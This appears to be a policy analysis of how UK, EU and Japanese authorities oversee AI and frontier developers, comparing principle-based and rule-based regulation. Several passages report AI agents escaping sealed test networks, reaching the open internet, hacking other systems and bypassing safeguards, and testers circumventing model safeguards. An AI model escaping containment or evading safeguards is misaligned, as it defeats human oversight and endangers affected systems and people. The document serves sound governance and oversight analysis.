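Ofcom (2026) presented its approach as a response to the government's request about the growth agenda. In its 2024 introduction, Ofcom had set out the government's five principles in a table. They don't appear in the 2026 introduction or in the chapter on principles, where Ofcom applies its own regulatory principles to AI. The first of these combines a "bias against intervention" with a willingness to intervene promptly where necessary.

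Ofcom may not have repeated the five principles in 2026 because it had already absorbed them thoroughly, but a simpler explanation is that the new government had asked about growth instead. The change of subject did not stop Ofcom from enforcing the law, since it had opened the Grok investigation about five months before it published the growth document. This is a reason not to rely much on either plan to predict what Ofcom will do.

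### The 2025 duties on data protection

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since given the ICO a legal duty to consider innovation. The ICO's main objective under the Act is to secure appropriate protection for personal data and promote public trust in how organisations use it. In its data protection work, it must also consider, where relevant, the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, the need to prevent crime and protect public and national security, and the fact that children may need special protection.

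These are ordinary duties to have regard, and the ICO was already subject to the growth duty, which requires something similar. The new wording may therefore make little practical difference.

Early signs of an effect are hard to find. In February 2026 an MP asked the ICO how it would balance protecting people from AI with the requirement to prioritise growth. William Malcolm, its executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the two "do not need to be in tension". He mentioned an advice service for innovators and the ICO's sandbox, which gives companies feedback on data protection while they develop a product. The sandbox had already been running for five years, so the 2025 Act can't explain why it exists. The ICO was also looking at ways to expand it with money from the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, but that funding alone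 could explain the ICO's interest in expanding it.

The 2025 Act's new powers look more important for frontier AI than its duties. The ICO will be able to compel witnesses for the first time and to require technical reports, which a third party can write at the company's expense. Malcolm said that in appropriate cases these reports would let the ICO "look under the hood at how these models are being constructed" and check how companies had tested the models for bias.

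In the South Wales facial recognition case, the supplier kept the details of its training data secret, and the police could not make it reveal them. The ICO could now try to get such details with an order. But this power helps only where a company is using personal data, and a report on bias doesn't by itself make anyone fix the bias.

Parliament has told the ICO to consider innovation, competition and growth, but it has not given the five AI principles the same status. Data protection law already contains binding rules on fairness and transparency, which reduces the imbalance.

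### What regulators told Parliament in February 2026

Malcolm and Breeze gave evidence alongside Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, the equality regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which nobody may sell without a regulator's permission. She asked whether any of the three could approve or reject a new AI product. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO had "no veto as such". Ofcom's plan for 2026 says that companies in its sectors can deploy AI without seeking its approval.

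The witnesses were fairly satisfied with their powers within their own remits. Malcolm thought the ICO could intervene wherever companies misused personal data. Stephenson said the EHRC had strong powers to gather evidence of discrimination, and that its problem was "less about powers" than about capacity.

They also acknowledged the limits of those remits. Breeze said that Ofcom can't regulate legal false information, except where it harms children, and that he knew of no other UK body that could. Malcolm accepted that foundation models raised open questions, including how people can use their right to have personal data deleted when it can't be removed from a trained model. When asked how hard it was to regulate AI, all three mentioned how quickly the technology changes.

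Regulators' resources differed a good deal. Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The EHRC's whole budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35% cut. In 2023, Computer Weekly reported, the EHRC had warned that the white paper's approach would fail unless the government funded regulators properly. The government later promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its 2025 spending review, but Stephenson said this "did not happen for us".

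She illustrates the shortage with the case of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising Black faces, failed to recognise him. The only way he could find to complain was to go to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. The government's fifth AI principle, contestability and redress, describes what he needed, but his help came from an equality regulator whose fixed budget limits how many people like him it can support.

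No one at the hearing mentioned the white paper or its five principles. The committee did not ask about them, and the witnesses may have thought them too familiar to bring up. But the regulators spent about an hour explaining how they oversee AI, almost entirely in terms of the laws they enforce and the staff they have. This suggests to me that the principles had little influence on their approach.

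### The committee's findings

In its September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said the gaps existed mainly because UK law applies to AI mostly when someone puts a system to use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Regulators can't test systems before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous. The committee also thought that large developers had far too much freedom to pass legal liability to the smaller organisations that deploy their systems.

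The regulators' record mostly fits that description. The ICO acted against Snap, whose chatbot ran on another company's model, and Ofcom investigated X as a social media platform. Meta is a partial exception. The ICO objected to how it planned to train its models, but could do so only because the training used personal data. The committee's claim about testing before release is slightly too broad, since Birtwistle had told the committee that medicine and some other safety-critical fields require evidence of safety first.

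*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) details the committee's 20 recommendations. The committee wanted to require prior approval for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and to make everyone in the supply chain responsible for checking for harm. It also proposed banning very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to escape effective human control. A single regulator would enforce these rules and could take systems off the market. The government's reply was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

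### No regulator without the principles

The government gave the principles to all its regulators at once, so researchers cannot compare UK regulators that received them with similar ones that did not. Foreign regulators are the nearest substitute, and the Irish and American examples suggest that UK regulators would have questioned Meta and examined the AI partnerships without the principles. But those were large, well-publicised cases in which any competent regulator might have acted.

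The four regulators with the fullest records were the least likely to have needed the principles, because they already had technical staff, laws that covered much of what AI companies do, and years of work on algorithms. A white paper could make more difference to a body such as the Legal Services Board or the exams regulator Ofqual, both of which published plans in 2024. A junior official there might have used Donelan's letter to persuade a board to discuss AI for the first time.

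A researcher could look for that effect by checking when AI first appeared in the smaller regulators' board papers and work plans from before March 2023. ChatGPT would complicate the comparison because it came out in November 2022, four months before the white paper, and probably put AI on many boards' agendas without prompting from ministers. Interviews with the staff who wrote the plans might separate ChatGPT's influence from the government's, especially if the staff remember what they were working on before the letter arrived.

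## How frontier AI developers are overseen under voluntary and binding rules

The ICO had authority over Meta because Meta planned to train models on personal data, and Ofcom had authority over X because X runs a social media platform. Neither regulator could examine a frontier model before release just because the model might be dangerous. In the UK, AISI does that work, but it has to ask developers for access. The European Union has given its executive, the European Commission, binding powers over the same developers. Japanese law requires companies to cooperate but sets no penalties. Five questions show how these systems differ: can the authority see a model before release, demand information, learn of incidents, stop a release, and fine the developer?

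### What AISI sees, and on what terms

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let the UK's new institute test their models before release. But in 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had been unable to access some of the models, according to Computer Weekly.

Access seems to have improved since then. A minister told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI had tested over 30 models (Hansard). Another minister described AISI as one of the only labs in the world that had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models (Westminster Brief). "Engaged with" could mean weeks of testing or a couple of meetings, so this claim is weaker than saying AISI tested every model.

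A minister confirmed to the Lords that AISI tested Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, before their launch. The peer who had asked about the models said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of both, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches (Hansard).

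Anthropic was not necessarily reckless. A developer can fix the specific weaknesses that testers report, and skilled testers with enough time can find some way around most models' safeguards. But Anthropic alone decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Even if AISI had thought the launch a serious mistake and told the company and ministers so, Anthropic could still have launched.

AISI's access may also depend on the US government, which might object even if a developer is willing to show AISI a model. In July 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain might be unable to rely on friendly countries for important technology. It pointed to US restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and to later limits on access to OpenAI's, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

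### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

On 13 October 2026 a different committee of MPs heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The first report from the committee's inquiry into AI, *Guardrails for growth*, came out five weeks later and listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

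1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No authority has a statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Developers face too few controls on how they train, contain and use models internally before release.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
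7. No authority can restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The first gap would cause problems even if Parliament filled all the others. AISI can measure how much a model helps a novice to attack a computer network, but no one has settled how much help is too much. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. An official with the power to stop a release would still have to choose a threshold, probably in a hurry and under pressure from the developer's lawyers.

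Pre-release testing can also come too late. A developer's staff may run a model for months before outsiders test it, so an agent can escape before AISI has seen the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

Open-weight models are difficult to regulate after release because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can then run. A regulator could order a company to switch off an online service but could not recall files that thousands of people had already downloaded.

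The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to a model, be told about an incident, or receive any response when it disagrees with a company's assessment. Among other measures, the committee wanted a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This would bind the companies themselves, unlike the five AI principles or the duty proposed in 2023.

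### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers had resisted giving AISI legal powers. When an MP asked about such powers in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave much the same answer in April 2026. In January 2026, a critic in the Lords complained that the government had stalled on its promised rules for the most powerful models and left companies "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

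The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill then gave Parliament an opening to consider AI oversight. The bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends these rules to data centres and to managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. It did not originally single out AI developers. Asked in Parliament whether the government would change the bill in response to AI-related vulnerabilities, the minister replied that it already covered data centres and that the government would keep the matter under review, according to Westminster Brief.

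UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill covers. They described this as a probing amendment, which peers table mainly to make a minister explain what a bill means, and they wanted to know whether the bill covered large language models and AI agents. Other amendments would have given AISI its first formal roles. Lord Tarassenko wanted companies whose systems rely on AI to follow AISI's guidance as well as the data protection regulator's. Baroness Harding wanted AISI to be able to ask digital service providers for a further report after an incident, with a deadline of no more than 14 days.

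The UK government's position shifted within weeks. On 4 September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. By 13 October, the government was planning changes to legislation and a new incident response, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). On 19 October, the government tabled a new clause.

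Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way for the government to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Smith's opinion piece opposing the clause, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), describes what much the same power would mean for developers. It says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

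The clause works through the supply chain. Under the bill, regulators can designate a company as a "critical supplier" if essential services depend on it. Smith argues that an AI developer could come within scope if an energy company or data centre used its model. Who relied on the model would matter more than its general capabilities or the developer's size. That suits a cyber security law, but it would be an awkward fit for the weaknesses the peer described in Fable and Mythos, because instructions for making a dangerous substance don't threaten a power company's network.

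It is also mostly a power to make rules later. Consultation with industry and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) will follow, so developers can't yet know which tests they would have to run or what would happen if they refused. Neither Smith nor Telecompaper mentions a power to stop a release, which ministers had been exploring in September.

Smith complained that peers would have only one real opportunity to scrutinise the clause, on 26 October. This is a fair criticism of the process, because ministers had given answers about regulating at the point of use for more than a year, then introduced inspection powers over foreign companies at the last substantive stage for amendments.

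The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The wording can change until both Houses agree.

Under the rest of the bill, the authorities would already learn more about some incidents. A company within its scope would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. This would apply even if nothing had stopped working yet. A frontier developer that ran a large data centre in the UK might have to report a breach there, but it would not have to report alarming behaviour by its model in a laboratory in California.

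### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a law of 2024 that applies directly in all 27 member states, starts from the model. Its duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (There are exemptions for some open-source models.)

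The Act places additional requirements on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models comfortably exceed. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before release. It must then evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

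A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model in Europe, and the Commission has no general right to test each model first. Its strongest powers apply once a model is available. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

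### A voluntary code with legal consequences

The Act's duties are broad enough that two companies could disagree in good faith about what it takes to "assess and mitigate" a systemic risk. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in the detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

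Signatories to that chapter promise to write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept, and to give the Commission a report on each new model by the time they release it. The code therefore addresses the first gap on the British committee's list, but it lets each company set and explain its own limit on acceptable risk. Signatories also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days if a model may have contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cyber security breach.

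Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and the European Commission can't fine a company merely for breaking a commitment in it. But under the AI Act, a provider can rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, while a provider that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also "take into account" a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

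That second provision is a weak duty, and the Act doesn't specify how much the commitments should affect a fine, or even whether they should raise or lower it. A company that signed the code and kept its promises would expect a smaller fine, while one that advertised its signature to attract customers and then ignored its commitments might reasonably expect no leniency.

The developer whose AI agent got out of a sealed test network and spent six hours on the open internet may have nothing to report under the Act if the agent did no harm. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the agent broke into someone else's system, the code's five-day deadline would probably apply. A signatory that waited two months would then find it very hard to argue that it had met its binding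 duty to report "without undue delay". The Commission can therefore use the voluntary deadline to judge whether a signatory has met the vaguer legal one.

### The Commission's first four months

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to a Euronews report relayed by The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

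A formal investigation would let the Commission build a case for fines or orders, but the companies have a serious defence. The Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before its provider puts it on the market. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the escapes therefore fall outside the Act. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters probably never considered whether an experiment becomes a real-world test when the agent leaves the laboratory without permission. The Commission might do better to rely on the duty to assess systemic risks, which expressly includes risks from a model's development, at least if the company has since released the model.

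The British committee identified weak controls on internal use as a gap in UK law. The EU may have a smaller version of the same gap, despite its binding rules.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan passed its AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law is mainly meant to promote AI. Its basic principles include strengthening Japan's research and international competitiveness, and keeping the development and use of AI transparent, since misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal data or copyright infringement. The law created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025.

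Companies that develop or use AI must try to put it to productive use and cooperate with national and local government measures under the law. The government can gather information, investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. It cannot fine companies or stop a release under the law. The duty to cooperate resembles the weak British duties, except that it applies to companies as well as public bodies.

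Nonbinding guidance can be effective in Japan, where ministries have long regulated through informal requests. Companies may legally refuse these requests, and the Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from punishing them for it, but they often comply to stay on good terms with officials who control other permits. Foreign AI developers with few permits to protect have less reason to comply.

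Sexualised images made with Grok tested this approach in January 2026. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, and the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider legal measures if it didn't, Reuters reported. The same month, Ofcom opened its investigation under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the EU's law on online platforms. All three authorities reacted within a few weeks, whether or not they could impose penalties. X had already announced new restrictions on Grok before Onoda spoke, so little of that change can be attributed to Japan's request. If the restrictions failed, the British and European authorities could demand documents and impose fines, while Japan would have had to find another law to act under.

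### What explains the differences

The table describes powers specific to frontier models, as of the start of December 2026. It leaves out regulators' powers under data protection, competition and online safety law.

| Can the authority... | UK | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| see a model before release? | Only if the developer agrees | No general right; code signatories must report on a model by its release | Only if the developer agrees |
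| demand information? | No | Yes | It can ask, and companies have a duty to cooperate, with no penalty |
| learn of incidents? | Only if the developer reports them | Yes, if they are serious | It can investigate, but developers have no specific duty to report |
| stop a release? | No | It can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | No |
| fine the developer? | No | Yes | No |

Most of the difference in how frontier AI developers are overseen comes from whether the rules are legally binding. The European Commission can fine a developer because the EU AI Act gives it that power. AISI would need similar legal authority to issue fines, however many staff it had.

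The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the world's most capable models before launch, although it has no legal powers. The European Commission has many powers but no general right to test models before launch, so legal powers don't explain who gets early access. The most likely reason is that developers benefit from working with AISI. Its specialists find weaknesses that a company would rather hear about in private, and it works closely with the security services. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributed AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent, and wanted the government to protect both. Developers may also be more open with testers who can't punish them, so new powers could make them less open, though nobody will know by how much until Parliament grants those powers.

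Enforcing binding rules also takes skilled staff. The Commission's AI Office said in 2025 that it employed more than 125 people, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and their work covered the whole AI Act. If the Commission orders an evaluation of a frontier model, it will need people who can carry it out or the money to hire them.

Developers have more reason to obey a regulator that controls access to a large market. A developer that defied the Commission would risk losing customers in 27 countries. The UK has less leverage, and Smith points out that it depends on American and Chinese models. She blames regulatory friction for delayed releases, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no law on frontier models, so its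 7% must have had other causes, which may include data protection rules or ordinary commercial decisions. Even if the AI Act caused the entire difference between the UK and the EU, that would be four releases in every hundred.

However, market size doesn't decide which countries pass strong laws. Japan has far more people than the UK but chose a law without penalties, mainly because its government wanted companies to adopt AI faster.

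Incidents and politics best explain the timing. British ministers defended regulating AI at the point of use until at least April 2026, then tabled inspection powers in October, after escaped agents and whistleblowers had put AI safety in the news. The incidents were not the only cause, because peers had been pressing ministers since August and a suitable bill was already before Parliament. Incidents also led the Commission to turn to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the EU had passed its law two years earlier, when such escapes were mostly hypothetical, so the Commission could start asking questions roughly ten weeks after its powers began. The UK government had to start by drafting a clause, and even if Parliament passes it in December, ministers will need to consult and write the regulations.

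## Arguments for and against principle-based oversight of frontier AI

A government that decides to bind frontier developers still has to choose how specific the law should be. It could require them to run particular tests before releasing a model, or simply to keep their models safe. The second approach is principle-based regulation, which sets broad aims and leaves regulators or firms to work out the details. The UK's five AI principles are broad and nonbinding, but a government can also make broad principles binding and fine companies that breach them.

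### The case for principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. The limit is easier to obey and enforce, but whoever sets it has to know what speed is safe. With frontier AI, often nobody knows which specific limits would be safe. If Parliament had listed in 2023 the dangerous abilities that developers must test for, it might well have left out an AI agent's ability to break out of a test network. A principle that models must be "safe and secure" would have covered such escapes from the start.

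Companies can also game rules. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A developer could similarly tune a model to a published safety test. But the case also shows the value of specific rules, because American law expressly banned such software, which gave prosecutors a clear breach to pursue. In her lecture *Principles Based Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black discussed the claimed benefits of principles, including flexibility, innovation, less box-ticking and less "creative compliance", which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

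American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants, but these did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and many considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulators moved towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues warn against taking the comparison with AI too far, because nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, at first knew more than the industry did.

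The UK government also argued that existing regulators know their sectors. This is a good argument for uses of AI, since a medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic tool better than a minister can. But it is weak for frontier models, because no UK regulator specializes in them and much of the expertise is inside the companies that build them. Schuett and colleagues therefore want developers to propose their own safety measures and a regulator to judge them. They think judging a measure is much easier than writing one.

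### The case against

A developer that must reduce risk to "an acceptable level" can't be sure it has complied, just as a driver who must go at a reasonable speed may not find out what that means until a court decides. The vague standard also means a careless developer can always claim to have met it.

Regulators may also apply the same principle differently. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, pointed out in its response to the government's consultation, *AI Whitepaper* (2023), that the plans seemed to let a sector regulator contradict the ICO about a requirement of data protection law. It suggested that one regulator lead on each shared issue, such as the equality regulator on discrimination. Even a single regulator may treat two companies differently. That can be sensible if one has a better safety record, but this discretion also allows favouritism.

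Principles also cost more to enforce, because someone has to judge each case. A regulator without AI specialists would probably rely on AI companies, just as councils without ecologists relied on property developers.

That reliance could lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, even without corruption. If officials learn what good safety testing looks like from three companies, they will tend to regard what those companies already do as good enough. Detailed rules don't remove the danger, since companies can dominate the bodies that write technical standards. Schuett and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the companies' self-interest is a reason to prefer principles or rules. It may be unwise to let self-interested companies interpret a principle, but they are also likely to look for loopholes in a rule.

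### Black's seven paradoxes

Black, who studied principle-based regulation mainly in finance, identified seven ways it can produce both a benefit and something close to the opposite (*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, 2008).

Principle-based oversight lets firms choose how to comply, but a firm that is afraid of getting it wrong may just copy its competitors. If a regulator approved one frontier developer's safety policy, lawyers at the other developers would have good reason to recommend the same policy, and the companies might stop looking for better methods.

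Firms will ignore a principle that nobody enforces. But if a regulator often punishes them for interpretations that seemed reasonable at the time, they will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principle will not last long.

Two of the paradoxes concern language. A principle can look vague but have a precise meaning for the people who use it, as "due regard" now does for equality lawyers. Principles can also help or hinder communication. A regulator and a company's board might agree that models should be "secure" without noticing that the board means safe from hackers and the regulator means unable to escape.

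Two more tensions arise inside the company. Principles let it design its own controls, but they can overload staff, who must make judgements that they could have avoided by following a rule. Principles may encourage staff to consider whether releasing a model is right, or they may lead staff to consider only whether the company could defend the release afterwards.

Black called trust the "ultimate paradox" because principle-based regulation can help create trust between regulators and firms but needs some trust to work. Some trust exists between frontier developers and governments, since the companies let AISI test models they could lawfully withhold. But MPs have heard from people who left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, which gives a regulator reason to check what the companies say.

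In *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, Black (2010) concluded that the financial crisis had badly damaged the reputation of principles. She still did not prefer detailed rules, which have many of the same problems and had done little better. She also distinguished between having principles in a rulebook and supervising firms according to them. A regulator could quickly add "safe and secure" to its rulebook, but it might need years to build a team that can question a developer's engineers.

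### The 2024 proposal

Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each requirement should be, rather than choosing one approach for all of frontier AI. In their view, the answer depends on how well the risk is understood, whether there is a known way to reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far companies' interests match the public's. They then ask whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should supply the detail. They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government published before the Bletchley summit in 2023.

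| Practice | Where it should start | Who should supply or check the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies that tie extra safeguards to dangerous abilities | Principle | Developers write the policies and regulators oversee them |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Principle | Developers design the tests, and independent testers take part |
| Reports on models, safety measures and incidents | Rule | Regulators, with advice from companies and civil society |
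| Security against theft and leaks | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Ways for outsiders to report flaws | Rule for ordinary software flaws, principle for flaws in the model | Regulators for software flaws; more work for standards bodies and companies on model flaws |
| Labels that identify AI-generated material | Mostly rules | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
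| Research on AI risks | Principle, with more specific terms for outside researchers' access | Bodies such as AISI could set priorities, and researchers choose their methods |
| Preventing misuse | Principle | Standards bodies set goals, and developers choose how to meet them |
| Checks on training data | Principle | Standards bodies could recommend methods, but may not have access to the data |

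They call this method coarse and say they are substantially uncertain about many of the placings. They recommend a rule for reporting because governments already know roughly what to ask for, and because companies may want to keep the answers secret. For testing, they recommend a principle because the methods were still crude in 2024. A model's full abilities may appear only when a skilled tester gives it the right tools and instructions, and the best way to do that differs between models.

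The proposal calls for close oversight. The principles would bind developers, and regulators would have powers to investigate developers and correct what they do. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices. Independent auditors would check whether companies had followed their own policies, and governments would urgently hire experts. As good practice became clearer, regulators would replace more of the principles with rules. The UK's 2023 white paper set out similarly broad principles but included almost none of this oversight.

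The recommendations depend on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve them.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can still judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

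Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

### How developments since 2024 bear on it

The EU's combination of broad duties and a detailed code has a similar structure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the code adequate. But because Meta refused to sign, the Commission must assess Meta's own methods separately, which is the kind of enforcement burden critics of principles expect. It is too early to say whether this structure makes models safer.

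The escapes of AI agents in 2026 strengthen the case for starting with rules on incident reporting. A developer doesn't need new science to tell a regulator that an agent reached the open internet. But these rules need careful wording, because the EU's definition of a serious incident may exclude an escape that does no damage.

AISI's testing has weakened the assumption that the authorities lack expertise, at least in the UK. But AISI's staff, who are the people in the UK best able to judge a safety case, still have no power to reject one. The UK could give AISI that power or put specialists into a regulator, but either would take time.

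Even a principle-based law needs a fairly precise rule about which companies it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that most AI-specific thresholds then relied on the amount of computation used in training. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 also set a $100 million threshold for the cost of training. Such thresholds are a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. A developer that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model might fall below these thresholds.

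*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on UK regulation, cites Schuett and colleagues in recommending principle-based requirements for frontier developers, overseen by a regulator that can adapt its rules. It also warns that the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach. That objection applies to any binding requirement, broad or specific.

### The dispute over a duty to have regard

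The UK government's 2023 consultation concerned a much smaller step, a duty on regulators to have due regard to the five AI principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, supported a duty but thought it would not be enough. UK Finance thought it might be suitable in principle but wanted to know how it would work.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) recommended a duty to have regard, combined with "strict transparency and accountability obligations". (The text puts the duty on "legislators", presumably a slip for "regulators".) The institute also called for much more funding, compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models, and for the government to explore a common set of powers for regulators, including powers over developers before harm occurs. In a national survey the institute published in June 2023, 62% of people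 said that laws and regulations on AI would make them more comfortable with it. This shows support for regulation in general, but not necessarily for a duty to have regard.

The Public Law Project (2023) objected that the duty would create no new substantive obligations or enforcement powers. In its own impact assessment, the government expected some uses of AI to breach the principles without breaking any law. Even with the duty, regulators might have been unable to stop those uses.

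The duty would also have left out public bodies that use AI. A regulator such as the ICO would have had to do more to promote transparency, but a department that used an algorithm to decide welfare claims would have had no new duty to disclose it. The charity wanted new obligations on those public bodies and described the government's approach as "hurt first, fix later". Its argument is mostly about government algorithms, but the duty would not have covered frontier developers either.

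UK Finance agreed that a duty would probably give the principles more force, but worried that five extra objectives could dilute or confuse regulators' mandates. It presumed that existing objectives would take priority and wanted the government to work out any conflicts before legislating. It also said a duty might be unnecessary if the voluntary approach worked. Its member firms would be subject to any resulting rules, so one would expect them to favour caution. But the worry about priorities was reasonable, because regulators later asked ministers much the same question about economic growth.

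The UK government accepted that every country would "ultimately" need some mandatory measures for AI. It gave much the same reasons for waiting as in the white paper, arguing that legislating too early could hold back useful technology and make it harder to adapt to new risks.

These are better reasons for delaying detailed rules than for delaying this duty. A regulator can consider safety before anyone fully understands the risks, and Parliament could have let ministers revise the principles without a new Act. UK Finance's point about conflicting objectives was a stronger reason to wait.

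The government also planned to use regulators' 2024 AI plans to help decide whether a duty was necessary. Because those plans mostly described existing work, ministers could conclude either that regulators needed no duty or that the voluntary principles had changed very little.

### One clause, strengthened in six steps

If Parliament gave the Tutoring Standards Office, the imaginary regulator that licensed an AI tutor, a single new duty to "have regard to the safety of frontier AI", nobody could easily tell when the duty applied or whether the Office had complied.

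Parliament could first specify which decision the duty covers by adding "when it decides whether to license a tutoring service that uses a frontier model". Officers would then know when to think about safety, and a parent could identify a breach. Public bodies in Scotland and Wales did not have that clarity when they had to work out what counted as a "strategic decision". But the duty would be less flexible, because the Office would not have to consider a new model if a company switched to one halfway through a licence.

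A requirement to publish reasons would make it harder for officers to decide first and fill in a form afterward. Outsiders could see whether the officers had asked for test results or just accepted the company's assurances. But each decision would take longer, and lawyers might turn the reasons into standard paragraphs. The Office would also have to leave out anything that could help people get around the tutor's safeguards.

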